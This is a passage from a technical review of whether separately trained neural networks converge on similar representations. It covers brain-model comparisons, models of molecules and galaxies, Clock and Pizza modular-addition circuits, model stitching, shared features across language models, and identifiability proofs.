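The unpaired rotations therefore came close to what matched photographs achieve. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the photographs did as well as the shared space, and leaving out any one person kept the score between 80% and 85%. These checks rule out luck and dependence on any one person, but not the influence of the encoders, which all had the same design and training objective. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say they have not yet separated the encoders' influence from the shape of the brain responses. The correlation between two people's lists of distances (RSA) was only 0.63 on average, which again shows that individual items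 can be matched without close agreement on distances.

The eight subjects also belong to one species and saw pictures from one collection, so the result is more like agreement between copies of one network than between different designs. Vision models matched the subjects' brains less well, even with maps fitted on matched photographs. The best model ranked the correct photograph first 51% of the time with a flexible linear map, and 29% when the map had to be close to a rotation.

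### Brain similarity and model size

If larger models represent the world more accurately, and brains also represent it accurately, then larger models should resemble brains more. Most studies test this by fitting a linear map from a model's vectors to brain activity and measuring how well the map predicts new recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, reports that Antonello and colleagues found that predictions improve logarithmically with the size of language models, so each doubling in size adds about the same amount.

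But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the linear map more numbers to predict from. According to the review, the benefit of size shrank or reversed when Lin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length. Another study in the review found that language models trained on 100 million words were almost as similar to brains as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence supports a link with scale, but Lin and colleagues' control weakens that conclusion, much as calibration weakened the trend in CKA.

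For vision models, the effect of size depends on the family. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues mapped each person's brain responses into the spaces of models of several sizes, then tested whether the response to one viewing of a photograph could be used to identify another viewing of it among the 515. From the smallest to the largest model, the average rank of the correct photograph improved from 25.3 to 20.3 in the AugReg family, which learned from labelled images, but worsened from 24.8 to 42.3 in the DINOv2 family. In the CLIP family it barely changed, from 23.2 to 22.4.

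## Models of molecules, proteins and galaxies

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from photographs and text that people put on the internet, and their training data overlap heavily. Agreement between them could come from the world or from the habits of the people who photograph and describe it. Models of atoms and galaxies offer a partial check. Physicists can calculate or measure many of the relevant properties, such as the energy of a crystal or the distance to a galaxy, so researchers can check agreement between models against facts that don't depend on the models. Scientific training data also overlap less than web text does, and the models differ more in design and input.

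### Fifty-nine models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, fed the same molecules, materials and proteins to 59 models. Many of these are closely related. Eight are versions of one design, Orb V3, and nine come from three general-purpose language models, each counted once for each of three kinds of prompt.

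| Kind of model | Input | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interatomic potentials | 3D positions of atoms | Orb, MACE, UMA, EquiformerV2, eSEN |
| Chemical language models | Molecules written as strings | MolFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT |
| Protein models | Amino acid sequences or folded structures | ESM2, ESM3, ProteinMPNN |
| General language models | Text, including molecules written as text | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GPT-OSS |

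An interatomic potential gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Machine-learned potentials are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations of energies, forces and stresses (*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, 2026). The most common string format for molecules is SMILES, which represents a molecule as a walk through its atoms and bonds, with parentheses for branches and digits for rings (*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, 2026). Ethanol, for example, is CCO.

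The comparison used 50,000 structures from each of five collections. QM9 holds small organic molecules and OMol25 larger and more varied ones. OMat24 and sAlex hold inorganic materials, and the fifth collection holds proteins. Edamadaka and colleagues took each model's last hidden layer and applied four measures:

- **CKNNA** is the version of CKA restricted to near neighbours that Huh and colleagues had used. Here it counts a pair of inputs only if one is among the other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models.
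- **Distance correlation** compares all the distances, much as RSA does, after adjusting for each input's average distance to the others.
- **Intrinsic dimension** estimates how many variables are needed to describe the points of one representation.
- **Information imbalance** takes each input's nearest neighbour in model A and looks up that neighbour's rank in model B:

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{n}\,\big\langle r_B \mid r_A=1\big\rangle$$

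Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the neighbour's ranks in the two models, *n* is the number of inputs, and the angle brackets denote an average. A value near 0 means A's nearest neighbours are also very close in B, and a value near 1 means they are no closer in B than random inputs. The value from A to B can differ from the value from B to A. For example, if A encodes the size and shape of a molecule and B only its size, neighbours in A are close in B, but neighbours in B can be far apart in A.

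Models with the same kind of input had the most similar representations, but models with different kinds of input were also similar. CKNNA between string models and interatomic potentials exceeded the highest values that the 2024 study reported for vision and language. The comparison favours the chemistry models because their inputs overlap more. A SMILES string specifies which atoms bond to which, and the QM9 molecules are all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string carries most of the information in the 3D positions, whereas a caption carries far less of what is in a photograph. Alignment between protein sequence models and protein structure models was almost twice as strong as in the best cross-input pairs for small molecules. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences and similar folds, so some of this alignment may only reflect that both kinds of model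 recognise protein families.

### Better models, or models with the same data

To test for convergence, Edamadaka and colleagues measured how accurately the interatomic potentials predict the energies of OMat24 materials. They first subtracted the part of the energy that a count of the elements predicts. Models with smaller errors were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium, which has 1.4 billion weights.

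Shared training data could explain much of this trend. UMA Medium learned partly from OMat24. Within the materials data, models of different designs trained on the same collection were more alike than models of one design trained on different collections. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to EquiformerV2 models trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on MPTraj, another materials collection. Training on OMat24 would therefore tend to make a model both better at predicting OMat24 energies and more like UMA. This doesn't explain why the trend also appears among EquiformerV2 models that share their training data, but each of those series has only three sizes.

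The energies that represent reality in these tests come from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Most of the materials models learned from closely related versions of the theory, so they could be converging on the approximation, including its errors.

Edamadaka and colleagues included a baseline with random representations, but they did not calibrate their scores by shuffling the inputs. This probably matters little for the OMat24 trend, because two unrelated models would share only about 0.05% of their 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 structures, and the researchers compared one fixed layer per model instead of searching for the best pair. A similar trend on QM9 could partly reflect model width, because it relies on distance correlation over only 1,000 molecules.

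### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

The study's most important result for the wider debate is that models that perform poorly can still have similar representations. On OMat24, which resembles the data most of the interatomic potentials trained on, the strong models agreed, while the weak ones differed both from them and from each other. Huh and colleagues found the same pattern among vision models. On OMol25, whose large molecules lie far outside most of the models' training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their information imbalance was low in both directions, meaning that they arranged the molecules in much the same way. The models also grouped by design on these molecules, whereas they grouped by training data on familiar materials.

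Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse onto representations that lack the information needed for large, complex molecules. Such a collapse can raise the similarity between models. Suppose two models encode only the mass of an unfamiliar molecule. Their representations will place almost the same molecules close together, although neither separates an acid from an alcohol of the same mass. The representations of two better models that each encode a different part of the chemistry would be less similar.

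The evidence for a collapse is mixed. CKNNA was lower on OMol25 than on OMat24, while distance correlation was higher, so the models agreed less about close neighbours among the unfamiliar molecules and more about their broad layout. Low imbalance in both directions shows only that two models hold the same information. The claim that they hold little information rests mainly on their poor energy predictions. Intrinsic dimension was about 10 on both collections, so the representations were no simpler on OMol25 by that measure.

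Still, the result shows that similar representations aren't necessarily accurate. Calibrating the similarity score against shuffled data doesn't solve this. Two models that both sort molecules by mass would score well above chance, because shuffling the molecules would destroy the match between them. Rising similarity is evidence that models are converging on an accurate representation of the world only if their performance on the same inputs also rises.

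Even then, a model that differs from the others is not necessarily worse. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of QM9 molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that MACE-OFF is overfitted, and note in support that Orb V3 does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. But MACE-OFF was trained on organic molecules, while Orb V3 and most of the other models were trained on inorganic materials, so MACE-OFF's different representation may reflect more relevant training data.

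### One galaxy, several telescopes

Different telescopes record the same galaxy at different wavelengths, as an image or as a spectrum (the amount of light at each wavelength). Duraphe, Smith and colleagues reported in *The Platonic Universe*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, that representations of such views generally become more similar as models grow. In a revised and much larger version of the study, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) calibrated both neighbour overlap and CKA against shuffled pairs and found less uniform results.

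The study matched galaxy images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a ground-based telescope, with infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) for about 1,670 galaxies, images from the ground-based Legacy Survey for 102,000, and spectra from the DESI instrument for 18,600. The image models came from ten families and had 15 million to 28 billion weights. Most had been trained on everyday images, and only AstroPT had been trained mainly on galaxies. Another model, Specformer, had been trained only on spectra.

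In the image comparisons, one network processes both telescopes' pictures, so a high score shows that this network represents the two views similarly, not that separate networks have similar representations. The comparison with spectra is the stronger test because it compares an image model with a separately trained model that was not trained on images.

The table gives calibrated neighbour overlap with the HSC images at *k* = 10, in percent, for the smallest and largest model in each of six families.

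| Family | Weights | JWST images | Legacy images | DESI spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 86 million to 632 million | 10.5 → 15.9 | 1.2 → 3.5 | 1.02 → 1.14 |
| AstroPT | 15 million to 850 million | 11.6 → 14.3 | 3.4 → 3.8 | 1.25 → 1.41 |
| ConvNeXt | 15 million to 198 million | 11.3 → 12.2 | 1.1 → 1.2 | 1.01 → 1.01 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 300 million to 1 billion | 14.3 → 13.2 | 3.0 → 2.1 | 0.82 → 0.89 |
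| DINOv3 | 21 million to 6.7 billion | 14.6 → 12.6 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3 billion to 28 billion | 11.5 → 7.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 1.18 → 0.50 |

The scores are small. The best overlap between images and spectra is 1.41%, or about one shared neighbour for every seven galaxies, though this is more than 20 times the chance level. Comparing the columns is misleading because the samples differ in size. Legacy images resemble HSC images more than JWST images do, and their CKA scores are higher in every model, but their neighbour overlap is lower, most likely because the Legacy sample is about 60 times larger.

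Borrell and colleagues counted how often similarity rose from one model to the next larger one, including comparisons between adjacent sizes of the same family. Neighbour overlap rose in 60 of 96 cases, compared with 48 expected by chance (p = 0.02). CKA showed no significant trend. Without DINOv3, the count was 51 of 69, but they excluded that family after seeing that it behaved differently. The test also treats the cases as independent, although the same models appear in several of them, so the p-value is probably too low.

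Size alone doesn't determine what a model converges towards. DINOv3's smaller models, the students, were trained to imitate its largest one, the teacher. On HSC images, neighbour overlap with the teacher rose from 25% to 29% between the smallest and the largest student, while average overlap with models from other families fell from 24% to 15%. Larger PaliGemma models have the same size of image encoder and add weights only to the language layers after it, and information about the galaxies decreased as it passed through those layers.

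### Shared neighbours without a shared predictor

Borrell and colleagues checked the representations against known physics. They trained linear predictors to estimate three properties of 45,000 galaxies from each model's representations: redshift (how much a galaxy's light has stretched, which indicates its distance), total stellar mass, and star formation rate relative to that mass. Larger models generally gave better predictions, with a rank correlation between size and accuracy of 0.59 for HSC and 0.51 for JWST. Within model families, models with better predictions also tended to have higher neighbour overlap (correlations of 0.68 to 0.72) but not higher CKA, which fits the Aristotelian hypothesis.

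*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on nearly the same models and surveys, found less support for an effect of size. The researchers examined the layers of 36 models and made 139 comparisons between surveys, all of which showed more similarity than chance, even after allowing for the search over layers. But after they accounted for representation width, model family and survey, larger models' representations were no more similar across surveys than those of smaller models, and in the final layer they were, if anything, less similar.

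To test whether predictors transfer between telescopes, Duraphe and colleagues then trained a linear predictor of redshift on each of 31 models' representations of HSC images and applied it unchanged to the same model's representations of JWST images. They also did the reverse. Within one survey, the average *R*² was 0.50. Across surveys, *R*² was negative for every model, with a median of −1.43, meaning the predictors did worse than guessing the average redshift. Yet all 31 models had neighbour overlap above chance between the two surveys.

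Both results can hold because neighbour overlap doesn't depend on where a set of points lies. Suppose a predictor reads redshift directly from one coordinate, and three galaxies with redshifts 1, 2 and 3 sit at 1, 2 and 3 in the HSC representation but at 11, 12 and 13 in the JWST one. The distances between them are identical, but every prediction is off by 10 and *R*² is −149. The failure doesn't show that the two arrangements have different shapes. A simple correction might restore the predictions, just as vec2vec had to learn a translation before one encoder could use another's vectors. The test does rule out swapping one representation for the other without a correction.

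Similarity was also a poor guide to which layer holds the most physical information. In all eight comparisons by Duraphe and colleagues, the layer that best matched galaxies across surveys predicted brightness, colour, size or shape less accurately than a layer chosen for prediction, with *R*² lower by 0.06 to 3.62.

Much of what the models share about galaxies remains unidentified. Borrell and colleagues found that removing the directions that predict redshift, stellar mass and star formation lowered neighbour overlap between pairs of models by an average of 7%, whereas removing random directions raised it by 7%. Those quantities therefore contribute to the overlap, but most of it remains without them. Duraphe and colleagues likewise found that most of the agreement across surveys remained after they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift. Some of the remaining agreement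 could come from physical structure that neither study measured. For pairs of images, some could also arise because two telescopes photographing the same patch of sky record the same tilt of the galaxy and the same bright neighbours in the frame.

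## Whether networks that solve the same task use the same algorithm

Similarity scores measure how a network arranges its inputs, but not what it computes from that arrangement. For a few small tasks, researchers can work out the computation from the weights and check whether separately trained networks solve the task in the same way. *Universality* is the idea that they do, using the same features (properties of an input that a network encodes) and circuits (groups of units and weights that carry out one step of the computation). The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face.

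### Adding with angles

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number *n*, called the modulus. On a clock, *n* is 12, so 7 + 8 = 15 leaves 3. Adding angles gives the same answer. The numbers are 30° apart, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

Other spacings work too. If consecutive numbers are 150° apart, 7 is at 330° and 8 is at 120°. These angles again add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, and 3 is also at 90°. The frequency is the number of 30° steps between consecutive numbers, which is 5 here.

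A network that adds in this way gives every candidate answer *c* a score and picks the highest. For inputs *a* and *b* and frequency *f*, the score is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f (a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

which is 1 when *c* is correct. With frequency 1 alone, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. At frequency 5 they score −0.87, so their totals over both frequencies are 0. The best wrong answers are now 1 and 5, with a total of 1 against 2 for the correct answer.

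A network can add angles by storing the sine and cosine of each and using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which requires multiplying numbers from the two inputs. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on modular addition did this with a handful of frequencies.

### One family of solutions, different members

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this analysis to groups. A group is a set of operations, any two of which combine into an operation in the set, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. Every finite group has a limited list of basic assignments of this kind, which we call matrix codes. For addition on a clock, they are essentially the rotations at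 each frequency.

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the inputs *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and add up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when *c* is correct, because the two matrices then cancel.

In a network trained on reorderings of five objects, two matrix codes accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Keeping only those two reduced the error on test data by 70%. Removing the more important one from the hidden units raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.8 that random guessing gives.

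Chughtai and colleagues then trained two network designs on seven groups, from four random starts each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 copies of one design on permutations, different copies learned different codes, with most learning two and some learning more. They took this as evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, and against *strong universality*, in which networks learn the same features and circuits.

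A preference for simplicity alone also doesn't explain which codes the networks learned. The smallest code, with a single number per operation, consistently appeared first. However, networks learned one 4 × 4 code more often than another of the same size, even though the less common one performs better for the same total size of weights. These networks were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about whether the bias towards simple solutions strengthens with scale, as Huh and colleagues claim.

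### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that changing a network's design can change the algorithm it learns for the same task. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. In a transformer, a step called attention sets how much weight each part of the input gets. Because these weights depend on the input, attention lets the network multiply. A network with ordinary attention added angles, a method they called the Clock algorithm. When they replaced attention with constant weights, the network used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

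A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 sum to 3, and their midpoint is at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also sum to 3, and their midpoint is at 45°, in the opposite direction. All pairs that sum to 3 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

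The method breaks down when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. The difference is visible in the scores, where *w* = 2π*f*/*n*:

$$\text{Clock} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{Pizza} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite positions on a circle. Pizza networks compensate by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its input vectors, and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got every sum right with three.

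Zhong and colleagues then varied attention strength continuously between the two designs, and also varied network width. The algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Widening a network at a fixed attention strength could therefore change its algorithm without affecting its accuracy. This fits poorly with the capacity hypothesis, which predicts that larger networks settle on one best solution, although these networks are much smaller than those the hypothesis concerns.

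Many networks that solved the task did not clearly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. The threshold was strict, so some of the others may have used imperfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues also found lines and more complicated curves.

### The case for one abstract algorithm

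McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these variants all implement one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. They compare the method to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures.

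For example, 12 is 3 × 4, and the sum 7 + 8 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 3 has both remainders. Numbers that share a remainder form a set called a coset, such as {0, 3, 6, 9} for remainder 0 after division by 3. The answer is the one number that lies in every relevant coset.

The theorem does not help with a modulus such as 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 5 on the 12-hour clock, the numbers nearest to 3 are 8 and 10, followed by 1 and 5. A unit with this frequency that responds most to the answer 3 also responds to these neighbours. Its response narrows the answer to a small set, and units with other frequencies rule out the wrong numbers in that set.

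They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network draws *m* frequencies at random, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than *δm* with probability at least *ρ*, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this gives 4 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 8 for a modulus of 5,900. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention.

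To test the description of single units, McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer units with simple waves of one frequency, and accuracy held over a wide range of designs and training settings. The networks still differed in detail. Later layers needed a more complex kind of wave in transformers than in plain networks. Plain one-layer networks without a learned vector for each input number used every available frequency instead of a few, and the researchers don't know why.

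McCracken and colleagues' account also addresses a challenge to Chughtai and colleagues. Stander and colleagues had examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used cosets, not matrix codes. Approximate cosets include ordinary ones, so the new description covers both clock addition and reorderings. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that it holds for all groups, but they did not test the many groups between these two.

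### Whether Clock and Pizza differ at all

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks have equivalent representations. Each first-layer unit receives the sum of two waves, one for each input number. If the two waves have the same phase in every unit, meaning that they peak at the same number, the units that share a frequency arrange all the input pairs in a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm does. If the phases are independent, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the Clock algorithm's circle in this layer.

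They tested this on the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. For a group of units that shared one frequency, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in both networks, as expected for a disc. They also trained hundreds of one-layer networks and recorded which input pair activated each unit most. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, networks with ordinary and constant attention differed by 0.024, and each differed by 0.097 to 0.124 from a network that adds the two input vectors. A network that keeps the two vectors separate learned a torus and differed strongly from the rest.

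Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus as the same kind of solution because a linear map flattens it into the disc. This is a loose sense of sameness, since the map loses information. For example, it sends the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8), which are separate points on the torus, to the centre of the disc.

The disagreement with Zhong and colleagues also arises partly because the two groups measured different things. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' final scores and how those scores respond to small changes in the inputs, whereas the new evidence comes mainly from the first layer. Two networks could share a first-layer disc and process it differently afterwards. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find nearly identical shapes in deeper layers, but much the same group produced both 2025 papers, and an independent replication would be more convincing. Two 2026 papers, *A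 Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, still describe Clock and Pizza as distinct, but they cite the 2023 result as background.

Other work supports the common structure, but not the exact shape of the units. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks that determine the answer by something like a vote across frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that plain networks learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values, instead of smooth waves. In both that paper and McCracken and colleagues' model, a unit's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases, which makes the angles add.

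### Equal outputs from unequal insides

Modular addition has so much mathematical structure that there may be few good ways to solve it. In less constrained tasks, networks with the same outputs could differ much more. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one regularity as several disconnected pieces, as if it had learned the rule for plurals separately for animals and for tools. It is entangled if those pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent of them. The paper challenges the belief that representations improve with scale, for which it cites Huh and colleagues, among others.

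Such faults would be hard to detect from outputs on ordinary data. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far and still differ once someone intervenes on the process that generates the data. The hypothesis challenges the inference that a network that performs well has an accurate model of the world. It does not rule out convergence, because large networks could all be fractured in similar ways.

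Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that model stitching, a seemingly more direct test that joins the front of one network to the back of another, can succeed even when the two networks use entirely different information. They trained one network to name the colour of plain coloured images and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the joining layer on plain colours, with each colour assigned to one digit. The digit network alone reached 99.0% on its own task, and the hybrid reached 100% on the colours at every joining point, although no image contained a digit.

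Smith and colleagues replaced the front network with random vectors. They created ten, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. The back of a digit network classified the copies successfully after they passed through a joining layer. This probably worked because the copies already form ten separate clusters, so the joining layer only has to move each cluster to a place that the back end assigns to the right digit. It would also explain why an untrained front end did badly in Bansal and colleagues' control, since an untrained network does not sort images into clean clusters.

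These last tests are unusual because the joining layer learns a different task from the one the back end was trained on. Smith and colleagues did this to make sure no shape information leaked through. In a test closer to normal practice, they used digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour per digit. Networks that had learned to use only colour still joined successfully to a network that used only shape.

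Stitching still has some value despite this failure. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on stitching error from the similarity of two representations, so similar representations should stitch well. Smith and colleagues' examples show that representations that stitch well need not be similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, an ICML 2026 paper, attributes the problem to ordinary stitching not checking invariances, the changes in an input that a network ignores. Changing only the digit or only the colour would distinguish a colour network from a shape network, because the first ignores the digit and the second ignores the colour.

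### Features shared across language models

Nobody can yet read a whole algorithm from the weights of a large language model, so researchers compare features instead. They often find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions and approximates each internal vector as a combination of a few of them. Each direction counts as a feature.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a single dictionary of 32,768 features for four families of language models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3). For each model, one adapter maps its internal vectors into a shared space and another maps them back. The dictionary was trained on 400,000 vectors, drawn equally from the four models, and 32 of its features are active for any input. It left 13% to 15% of the variation in the four models' vectors unexplained, and 11% for OLMo, which was not used to train the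 dictionary.

To test whether what the shared dictionary's reconstructions leave out matters, the study replaced a model's vectors with those reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. It compared the result with using a dictionary trained on that model alone and with replacing the vectors with zeros. The shared dictionary kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the single-model dictionary's advantage over zeros.

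The study also compared the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models. It scored the overlap between two lists as the number of inputs they share divided by the number that appear in either. The median score over 590 features was 0.569, which would mean about 73 shared inputs if each list had 100. The features were candidates chosen for closer analysis, so the median may not represent the whole dictionary. The adapters also translate between the models before the comparison, so the result shows that one set of features can describe several models, but not that each model would yield the same set on its own.

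Features can vary between dictionaries even within one model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of different sizes for two text-embedding models. Only 59.7% of features in the Gemini model and 66.4% in the Nemotron model had a match in every comparison, and common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. Some apparent differences between models may therefore come from the dictionaries.

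### The level at which solutions agree

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed a description we use. All networks that do modular addition perfectly have the same outputs by definition, but even those with the same architecture have different circuits, because they learn different frequencies or matrix codes. The best evidence for universality is at the intermediate level of the abstract algorithm.

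A description at that level is informative only if a network could solve the task without fitting it. McCracken and colleagues' account meets this condition, since a network that memorised the full addition table would not fit. Networks can also share an algorithm while their outputs differ. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes networks that were trained on heavily mislabelled sums and got only 0.40% of answers right. Idealised networks built from their phases got 95.8% right, so the trained networks contained the structure for correct addition but did not use it successfully.

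Differences between circuits matter most when conditions change. Clock and Pizza networks both solve every sum when intact, but when only one frequency is left, the Pizza network fails on nearly opposite inputs and the Clock network does not. This difference could not be predicted from knowing that two networks share an abstract algorithm. The evidence for language models is weaker still, because a shared dictionary of features does not show what the models compute with those features.

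## Proofs that representations must agree, and what they assume

Modular addition is unusual because researchers can explain why separately trained networks reach related solutions. For most networks they can only measure agreement, which does not show whether training had to produce it. Several groups have therefore tried to prove that training must produce agreement. Each proof starts from a training objective and a description of the data, and shows that any network that does well enough must learn one particular representation, apart from a permitted change such as a rotation. Statisticians call this property identifiability. The permitted change matters as much as the agreement, because rotating a representation preserves its neighbours and distances, while stretching it can change both.

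### The endpoint proposed in 2024

Huh and colleagues propose one possible form of the shared representation, which they derived for a simplified world. This world is a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, and each photograph or sentence belongs to exactly one event.

The network in the derivation is a contrastive learner that has to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are observations that occur close together in time, within a fixed window. Negative pairs are observations drawn independently of each other. The network gives each observation a vector *f*, and the dot product of two vectors is its score for how likely the pair is to be positive. The argument has three steps:

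1. The best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of the odds that it is positive.
2. If a share *p* of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives these odds as *p* P(a,b) divided by (1 − *p*) P(a) P(b), where P(a,b) is the probability that events a and b form a positive pair.
3. Taking the logarithm gives

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which the colour study computed from pixels. The second term is the same for every pair, so it does not affect distances. A common variant, in which the network picks the true partner from several candidates, gives the same result apart from an overall scale.

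Because each event has one photograph and one sentence, the probabilities are the same for photographs as for sentences. An ideal vision network and an ideal language network therefore have the same PMI for every pair, and their representations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

A made-up world has three events: a beach (probability 0.3), a sandcastle (0.3) and a stone castle (0.4). The probabilities are for pairs in the order shown.

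| Pair | Probability | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, sandcastle | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Beach, stone castle | 0.02 | 0.12 | −1.79 |
| Sandcastle, stone castle | 0.02 | 0.12 | −1.79 |
| Beach, beach | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Sandcastle, sandcastle | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Stone castle, stone castle | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Now suppose that the captions say only "a beach" or "a castle". The caption "a castle" covers two events, so a beach and a castle appear together in the language network's data with probability 0.15, compared with 0.21 by chance. The PMI is −0.34, which matches neither of the two values in the photographs.

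The change also affects which events are nearest neighbours. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of each event's PMI with itself, minus twice the PMI of the pair. In the vision network, the sandcastle is at a squared distance of 0.29 from the beach and 4.9 from the stone castle. In the language network, the two castles share a single point, at a squared distance of 1.3 from the beach. The sandcastle's nearest neighbour is the beach in the vision network and the stone castle in the language network. More training doesn't close this gap, because it only brings each network closer to its own endpoint. More detailed captions would close it, which fits the finding that longer captions raise the similarity between real vision and language models.

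Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof holds only for one-to-one observation. It also doesn't apply to some worlds, because no set of vectors has the required dot products. Suppose that lightning (probability 0.25) and thunder (0.4) form a pair with probability 0.2, while lightning pairs with itself with probability only 0.03. The squared distance between their vectors would have to be −1.9 or lower, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues give a condition that guarantees suitable vectors exist, but it assumes that no two different events co-occur more often than chance. Sandcastles and beaches violate this assumption. The condition isn't necessary, however, since suitable vectors exist in the castle example if the constant term is at least 0.59.

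The endpoint is also not a full model of the world, because PMI depends only on how often events occur in pairs. Two worlds with the same pair frequencies but different patterns among three or more events would have the same endpoint. The endpoint depends on the window that defines a positive pair, and nothing ensures that image and text training use comparable windows.

### Equal predictions fix the last layer up to a linear map

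Some older proofs do not assume an idealised world. Many classifiers and language models turn the input *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), keep a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible answer *y*, and give each answer a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)). In a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token, a word or part of a word.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their vectors *f*(*x*) differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof is short:

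1. Choose two answers. Both models give the same ratio between their probabilities.
2. The logarithm of that ratio is the dot product of *f*(*x*) with the difference between the two answers' vectors. This dot product is therefore equal in the two models.
3. If *f*(*x*) has *M* coordinates, repeat this for *M* pairs of answers. This gives *M* linear equations linking the two models' vectors.
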